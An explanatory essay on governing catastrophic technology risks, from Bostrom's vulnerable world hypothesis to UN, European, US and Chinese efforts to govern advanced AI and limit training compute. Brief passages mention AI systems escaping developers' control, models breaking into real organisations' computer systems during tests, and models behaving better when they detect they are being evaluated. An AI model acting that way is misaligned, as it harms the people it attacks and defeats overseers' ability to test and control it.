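Nick Bostrom made the most far-reaching argument for stronger powers in his 2019 article "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made an atomic bomb from sand and a few household materials. Until physicists worked out the relevant science, nobody knew that this was impossible.

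The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably settle the most serious conflicts between states, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones.

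Suppose a million people could each build such a weapon, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance of at least one attack in a year would be about 63 percent. If the police stopped 99 percent of attempts, the annual chance would fall to about 1 percent, but the chance over a century would still be about 63 percent, so policing would have to be almost perfect to keep the long-term risk low.

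Bostrom therefore considers two remedies. Extremely effective preventive policing would deal with individuals, and strong global governance would deal with states that profit from arms races or from damaging something they share. His most extreme illustration is a device that everyone would wear, with cameras and microphones that computers and officials monitor. He suggests that governments might develop the ability to introduce such a system quickly, in case someone invents a technology that would destroy civilization by default. He does not claim that his vulnerable world hypothesis is true or that governments should introduce the system now.

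A world authority with enforcement powers could itself cause an existential catastrophe by becoming a permanent tyranny. If it could stop every secret weapons project, it could also stop every opposition movement, and no neighbouring state would remain to shelter its critics or defeat it. Nobody knows the actual risks, but suppose the annual risk of a war that ended civilisation were 0.5 percent, or about 39 percent over a century. If the authority cut this to 0.1 percent but added a 0.2 percent annual risk of permanent tyranny, the total risk over the century would fall to about 26 percent. If the added risk were 0.6 percent, the total would rise to about 50 percent.

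Bostrom acknowledges this danger, and thinks the powers might be worth having only if the world is vulnerable enough. Advocates of a world authority can add that a handful of leaders already have the power to destroy much of civilisation, with few checks on them. They can also propose courts, narrow mandates and powers that expire. But a body strong enough to overrule the great powers might also be able to ignore its own courts. Less drastic measures might also work against some black balls. Better ventilation and protective equipment, for example, would make many engineered viruses less deadly without anyone watching people in their homes.

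### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who would use such powers, and against whom. They are responding to Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations who argued in 2020 that governments should treat humanity's survival as a matter of security policy, as they do national survival. They draw on securitisation theory, which holds that leaders who persuade people that something threatens their survival can justify measures that would otherwise be unacceptable, such as suspending civil liberties.

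Hobson and Corry object that "humanity" has no single voice, so someone has to define its interests, and a powerful state could present its own interests as everyone's. Speaking of "humanity" also obscures the fact that some people create far more of the danger than others, and some are far more exposed to it. Emergency measures against a military threat can end if the threat passes, but existential risks are uncertain, and a risk that might materialise at any time could justify such measures for ever. Hobson and Corry see Bostrom's surveillance scheme as a sign of where this reasoning may lead.

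Hobson and Corry rely mainly on history and political theory, and they warn of a danger without estimating how likely it is. But the nuclear record gives their concern some support. The Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran, while the five states that can veto sanctions are keeping and modernising their own nuclear weapons. A defender of the system could answer that more nuclear-armed states would make everyone less safe, including people in poor countries, even if the rule against them is unfair. Hobson and Corry don't say what should happen when a government really is endangering the world and won't stop.

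Appeals to humanity can also help weaker states. The countries that wrote the nuclear ban treaty challenged the world's most powerful governments by pointing to the likely effects of nuclear war on people everywhere, though those governments have so far been able to ignore them.

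## Who is to govern the risks of advanced AI?

The American and Chinese governments have the most direct control over the risks of advanced AI, because most of the leading developers and their computing centres are in those two countries. Since 2025 the UN has offered its members shared scientific advice and a regular meeting on AI, but UN officials can't inspect an AI model or stop a company from training one. Binding rules for developers come from national governments, the European Union and some American states.

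### Why a few governments matter most

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in data centres that cost billions of dollars. Few companies can afford this, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in known AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's most powerful supercomputers, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing.

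A few other places control supplies that the United States and China both need. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, South Korean firms make most of the memory those chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and has since relaxed some of the limits. The Dutch and Japanese governments restrict sales of chip-making machines.

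The US government could require an American company to test a model before releasing it, protect it from theft or stop training it. The government of Barbados could impose none of these requirements, yet a system that escaped its developers' control could kill people in Barbados as easily as in California. Because other countries bear much of the danger, a country that leads in AI has the same reason to race ahead as a country building a new weapon.

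The number of governments needed varies with the danger.

| Danger | Governments that could do most to reduce it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| A leading developer loses control of its own system | Those that host the developers and data centres, above all the United States and China | Require tests, or stop the system's training and use |
| Spies or thieves steal a leading model | The same governments | Set security rules for companies |
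| AI contributes to a nuclear war | The nine nuclear-armed states | Keep people in control of the weapons |
| Criminals misuse a downloadable model | Nearly all | Police misuse and guard dangerous materials |
| Attackers use AI against banks, hospitals or power grids | Nearly all | Repair weaknesses and train emergency teams |

Managing the risks of downloadable models takes many governments because nobody can recall a model once it is released. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, copy it and remove its safeguards. Most of the best downloadable models are Chinese, but American and French companies publish others. If one of these models could help a terrorist make a virus, every country where companies sell made-to-order DNA would need those companies to screen their customers.

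A few governments could still give the rest time to prepare. Downloadable models trail the most capable ones by some months. If the gap is eight months and a company reports a dangerous new ability as soon as it finds one, DNA suppliers, banks and hospitals would have about that long to strengthen their defences before a downloadable model had the same ability. They would lose that time if the company kept its discovery secret.

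### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both ideas came from the 2024 UN report *Governing AI for Humanity*, as Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances* explains.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They review existing research and write a yearly report, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. For example, they can report that a safeguard often fails, but cannot recommend that governments ban the models that rely on it.

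The United States opposed the panel when the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel, which includes two American academics, an overreach of the UN's mandate.

In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could do catastrophic harm, either by itself or through misuse, according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a page from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC). The panel also found that the technology was moving faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt. In November it published a shorter paper on helping countries manage AI, in which it encouraged them to test models in their own languages. Many models perform much worse and can be less safe in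 African languages and Caribbean creoles, so a model that passes a safety test in English might fail it in another language.

The panel has no right to examine a company's unreleased models. Leading companies have models more capable than those they sell, so the panel's members may learn of a dangerous ability long after the developer does. A government could shorten this delay by making companies share their test results, but the panel can't order governments or companies to act.

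The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres told the delegates that their societies were part of an experiment "without a plan and without consent", according to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. GDN Online reported that the meeting was for discussion and was never meant to produce a treaty. Its rules provide for a non-binding summary by its two chairs.

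The meeting's clearest achievement was its attendance. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This fits with earlier UN figures, cited by Zeng and colleagues, on participation in seven major AI governance initiatives. Only seven states had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none.

The panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI, so their members can't address the use of AI in nuclear command systems, one of the most direct ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe.

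### Guterres's call from Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026 Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, the country's capital. At its close he asked UN members to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted them to develop it within a year. A UN News report, which appears in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), lists what he wanted it to include:

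- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- safeguards and standards
- basic requirements for transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support for countries that need help to carry these out.

Three days earlier, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, described the framework as neither a treaty nor regulation. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), he says that countries could use the framework to build their own AI safety institutions. The US government has published voluntary guidance of this kind since 2023, under almost the same name. A health ministry might use a UN version to decide what to ask before it buys an AI system, and two countries might use it to compare their test results.

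Independent oversight would be much harder to provide through a voluntary document, because overseers would need access to private companies' models, which only the companies or their governments could grant. If governments meet the one-year deadline for the framework by leaving oversight vague, it will not deal with the most dangerous models.

The case for helping poorer countries is easier to make. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. In its Call to Action, the summit asked governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also proposed that countries share regional pools of AI chips. Local researchers could then test models themselves, though that would do little to prevent an accident at a leading developer.

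Mottley wanted customers to have some power of their own. In an interview, she agreed that a company should pay when its AI system breaks into a Barbadian bank, and that Barbados needed a "kill switch" to block the company's models in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. A government could write that into a contract for a service that the company runs, but the switch would not stop a model that criminals had downloaded or an attack from computers in another country.

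The organisers had not planned a negotiated agreement, so no government took on a new duty at Bridgetown. The United States was due to send a senior diplomat, and China was due to send experts. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to do the work.

Guterres took the proposal to the Security Council the next day. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked for common baselines for frontier models and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks. He said the countries with the greatest AI capabilities had the greatest responsibility. He also discussed the military dangers that the panel and the Dialogue are not allowed to cover, and called the possible use of AI in nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe".

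The Council was holding an open debate, in which governments make speeches but do not have to decide anything. It had started some regular work on the subject, though, through an informal group of experts on technology, peace and security that first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). In the same month, about 100 countries failed to start talks in Geneva on a binding agreement about lethal autonomous weapons. The Council could in theory order states to control dangerous AI, as it did with nuclear materials in 2004, but the United States and China can each veto any such order.

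### What governments want

The American government has repeatedly rejected international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally. A year later President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, and Guterres warned of the risks within days, as CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reports. Trump's tone had softened by November 2026, when he said he did not mind guardrails if they didn't leave the country far behind China. But he also told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

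Americans object not only to the effect on speed but also to giving other governments, some of them authoritarian, a say over American companies through a global regulator. Those governments might use safety rules to demand censorship or to learn how the best models work. Supporters of international rules need an answer to this, such as a mandate that covers a few catastrophic dangers and excludes what people may say or read.

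China presents itself as a supporter of the UN. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 backs the UN as the main channel for governing AI, and in the same month China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. It also wants fewer restrictions on technology and objects to American limits on chips. This position appeals to developing countries that want access to AI, and it constrains China little because the UN's present bodies have no power over Chinese companies. Letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would test China's support for the UN much more.

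European leaders are more willing to accept binding rules, perhaps partly because they have fewer leading developers to protect. In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland jointly called for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The statement's first signatories included the European Commission's president and the leaders of Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. Britain was not among them, but in November it agreed to work with Norway on AI security and international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

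Smaller and poorer states mostly want a say in the rules and access to the technology. Mottley complained at Bridgetown that small states often have no chance to comment on rules that affect them. These aims can conflict with safety measures. Downloadable models are the cheapest way for a poor country to obtain advanced AI without depending on a foreign company, so its government may oppose limits on publishing them, even though it would struggle to cope if criminals misused one.

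### Agreements outside the UN

By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had endorsed the Norwegian and Finnish statement. The United States and China were not among the first signatories, but several states with some influence over the AI industry were. The Netherlands is home to ASML, and the United Arab Emirates is building very large data centres.

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched a second statement, published in English as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories promise to build on existing frameworks to set up a common one for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to share alerts about serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed, and that companies promised mechanisms for shutting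 models down. Two weeks later, Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

The Paris Call has the advantage that companies signed it themselves, so OpenAI and Anthropic made promises that their own government had not. But the United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the signatories at its launch, and the French safety group CeSIA said the text was weak. It provides for outside testing only "where appropriate", and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could therefore keep every promise in it and still release a model that another signatory considered too dangerous. Macron wants governments to open their markets only to companies that accept its principles, which would give companies a stronger reason to sign, but the text does not include this condition.

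The United States and China have also begun to talk directly about AI. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America pointed out that this agreement did not appear in any of the written statements from the talks.

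An incident channel between the US and Chinese governments could help even if they agree on little else. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and Meta each acknowledged that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests. If an American model did this to a Chinese electricity company, officials in Beijing might think the US government had attacked them. American officials could use the channel to explain the accident and help end it. Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe them, and might reasonably ask for evidence that the model's developer would prefer to keep secret.

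Specialists in several governments already test frontier models. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023, and in 2024 these joined others in an international network that does not include China. The institutes have skills that an international inspector would need, and they can compare methods without waiting for a treaty. However, they rely largely on companies' voluntary co-operation, and the British institute can't stop a company from releasing a model that does badly in its tests.

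Only domestic and European law gives officials power over a developer. The EU's AI Act makes companies assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful models and report serious incidents. It presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of such models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The act applies to American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe, but it gives European officials much less control over a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories abroad.

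The United States has relied mainly on state law. California requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Chinese law requires companies to assess the safety of many public AI services and to label AI-generated content. Those rules give Chinese officials much control, but they are also a means of political censorship, so other countries are unlikely to accept them as a model for global safety.

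| Arrangement | United States | China | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Voted against the panel's members | Supports them | No |
| Norwegian and Finnish call | Not among the first signatories | Not among the first signatories | No |
| Paris Call | Did not sign at the launch | Did not sign at the launch | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Takes part | Takes part | No |
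| Network of AI safety institutes | Founding member | Not a member | No |
| EU AI Act | Covers American companies that offer models in Europe | Covers Chinese companies that offer models in Europe | Yes |

### Publishing how well governments comply

Several researchers and governments want to give an international body some oversight of AI. In the least intrusive version, the body would review what governments do and leave them to supervise the companies. Zeng and colleagues propose such a system, centred on the UN. They wrote their report in November 2025 and circulated it again a year later.

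Under their plan, national governments would have the main responsibility for AI safety. Each would pass laws and would test and certify high-risk systems. International organisations would regularly assess how well countries kept their commitments and publish the results, so a government that broke its commitments or withdrew would damage its reputation. Companies and research institutions would have to carry out standard risk assessments and share information while developing models. Countries with leading developers would bear more of the responsibility for frontier models. Some commitments would be voluntary, and treaties under the UN would make others binding.

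The plan would require governments to accept outside review, make their companies disclose risks, and agree to binding arbitration. A reviewer could easily check whether a country had passed a testing law, but not whether it was running a secret military project. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the world lacks effective ways to verify commitments on AI. A government that expected a decisive advantage from breaking a promise might also care little about its reputation.

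Supporters can reply that most countries have no frontier project to hide. Reviews would show which countries lacked a regulator or had failed to report an accident, and poorer countries could use the findings to ask for help. The system might also begin before governments had agreed on inspectors.

American officials would probably also object to the report's closeness to China. It criticises export controls and exclusive groups of states in terms close to Chinese policy, and many of its contributors work for Chinese companies or public bodies. However, its other leader works at the University of Cambridge, and contributors came from several continents. A review of compliance could be useful whoever proposed it, but American officials would want evidence that the reviewers were independent of the Chinese government.

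### Acting when a model crosses a threshold

The Norwegian and Finnish call is for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring governments together when AI reaches certain levels of capability. For example, governments might agree in advance to meet as soon as a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Astronomers likewise chose the threshold for asteroid warnings in advance.

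For this to work, the governments that host developers would have to require testing, let qualified outsiders examine the models, and tell the institution promptly when a model crossed the threshold. Evaluators could test for this by giving the model parts of the dangerous task under secure conditions and comparing its performance with experts'.

Observers in other countries cannot examine an AI model independently, as they can an asteroid. The model may be on a company's private computers, and evaluators see only what the company gives them. Their tests may also miss an ability that appears later, when someone finds a better way to instruct the model. A model may even behave better because it detects that it is being tested. An institution that relied too heavily on test results could therefore reassure governments about a dangerous system.

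Tests can still reveal some dangers before release, and evaluators can improve the tests by studying failures and near misses. The call would help by combining testing with shared reports of serious incidents. But it doesn't commit governments to do anything when they meet. The most cautious governments might want to halt the model's use while the host government wants to protect its lead.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

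In 2023 Robert Trager and other researchers proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Its staff would check whether each country's regulator met agreed safety standards, much as auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization check national aviation authorities. They would not need to inspect every developer, so companies could keep more of their secrets.

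Member states would write the standards into their own law and refuse imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries. They would also refuse to sell those countries the chips needed for advanced AI. The method resembles the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

The United States would be very hard to exclude. Its companies design most of the leading chips and provide computing services that other countries rely on, and it could respond to an import ban with tariffs. China could do without some foreign markets and make more of its own chips. A group without either country might therefore punish small states for weak rules but have almost no effect on the largest developers.

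Trager's plan would be more credible if the United States or China joined. It could also start with a narrower condition, such as proof that a country requires independent tests for the most powerful models. The EU already makes companies accept its rules before they sell models in Europe, so conditions on market access have some force even if neither country joins. Officials would find it harder to trace which AI helped design an imported machine, because the machine may contain no sign of it.

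### Limiting the computing power

The most restrictive proposals would stop companies from training very powerful models until scientists knew how to control them. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft agreement of this kind. Under it, governments would ban training above a fixed amount of computing, register large collections of advanced chips and let other parties monitor those chips. They would also restrict research that could make the limits ineffective.

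The United States and China would both have to halt some of their most valuable projects. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would need to help track chips and chip-making machines. Inspectors could compare factory sales records with the chips in each data centre, and look for undeclared centres by monitoring construction and electricity use.

Large training runs are fairly easy to detect. Suppose governments ban any run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. A company would need about 29,000 chips to reach that limit in 100 days. The chips would fill a large building and use as much electricity as a town.

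Developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. If the amount needed for a given ability fell to a sixth each year, about 800 chips would be enough after two years, and a government could hide those much more easily. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller centres, including many that did ordinary scientific or commercial work. The two governments would also delay any medical or economic benefits of better models, without knowing for how long.

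Advocates of a limit on computing power reply that governments could lower it as methods improved, and that restrictions on research would slow the improvement. They think slower progress is worth it if the alternative is a serious chance of extinction. Chips are relatively easy to track because only a few factories can make the best ones. Restrictions on research would be harder to enforce, since a researcher can work out a better method with a small computer or none.

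The United States and China would also have to settle who would open up to inspection first, a question that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. They could begin with smaller steps, such as exchanging counts of the chips in a few declared data centres and letting each other's specialists check them. Either side could withdraw if it found the other's figures were false, before giving up any of its own models.
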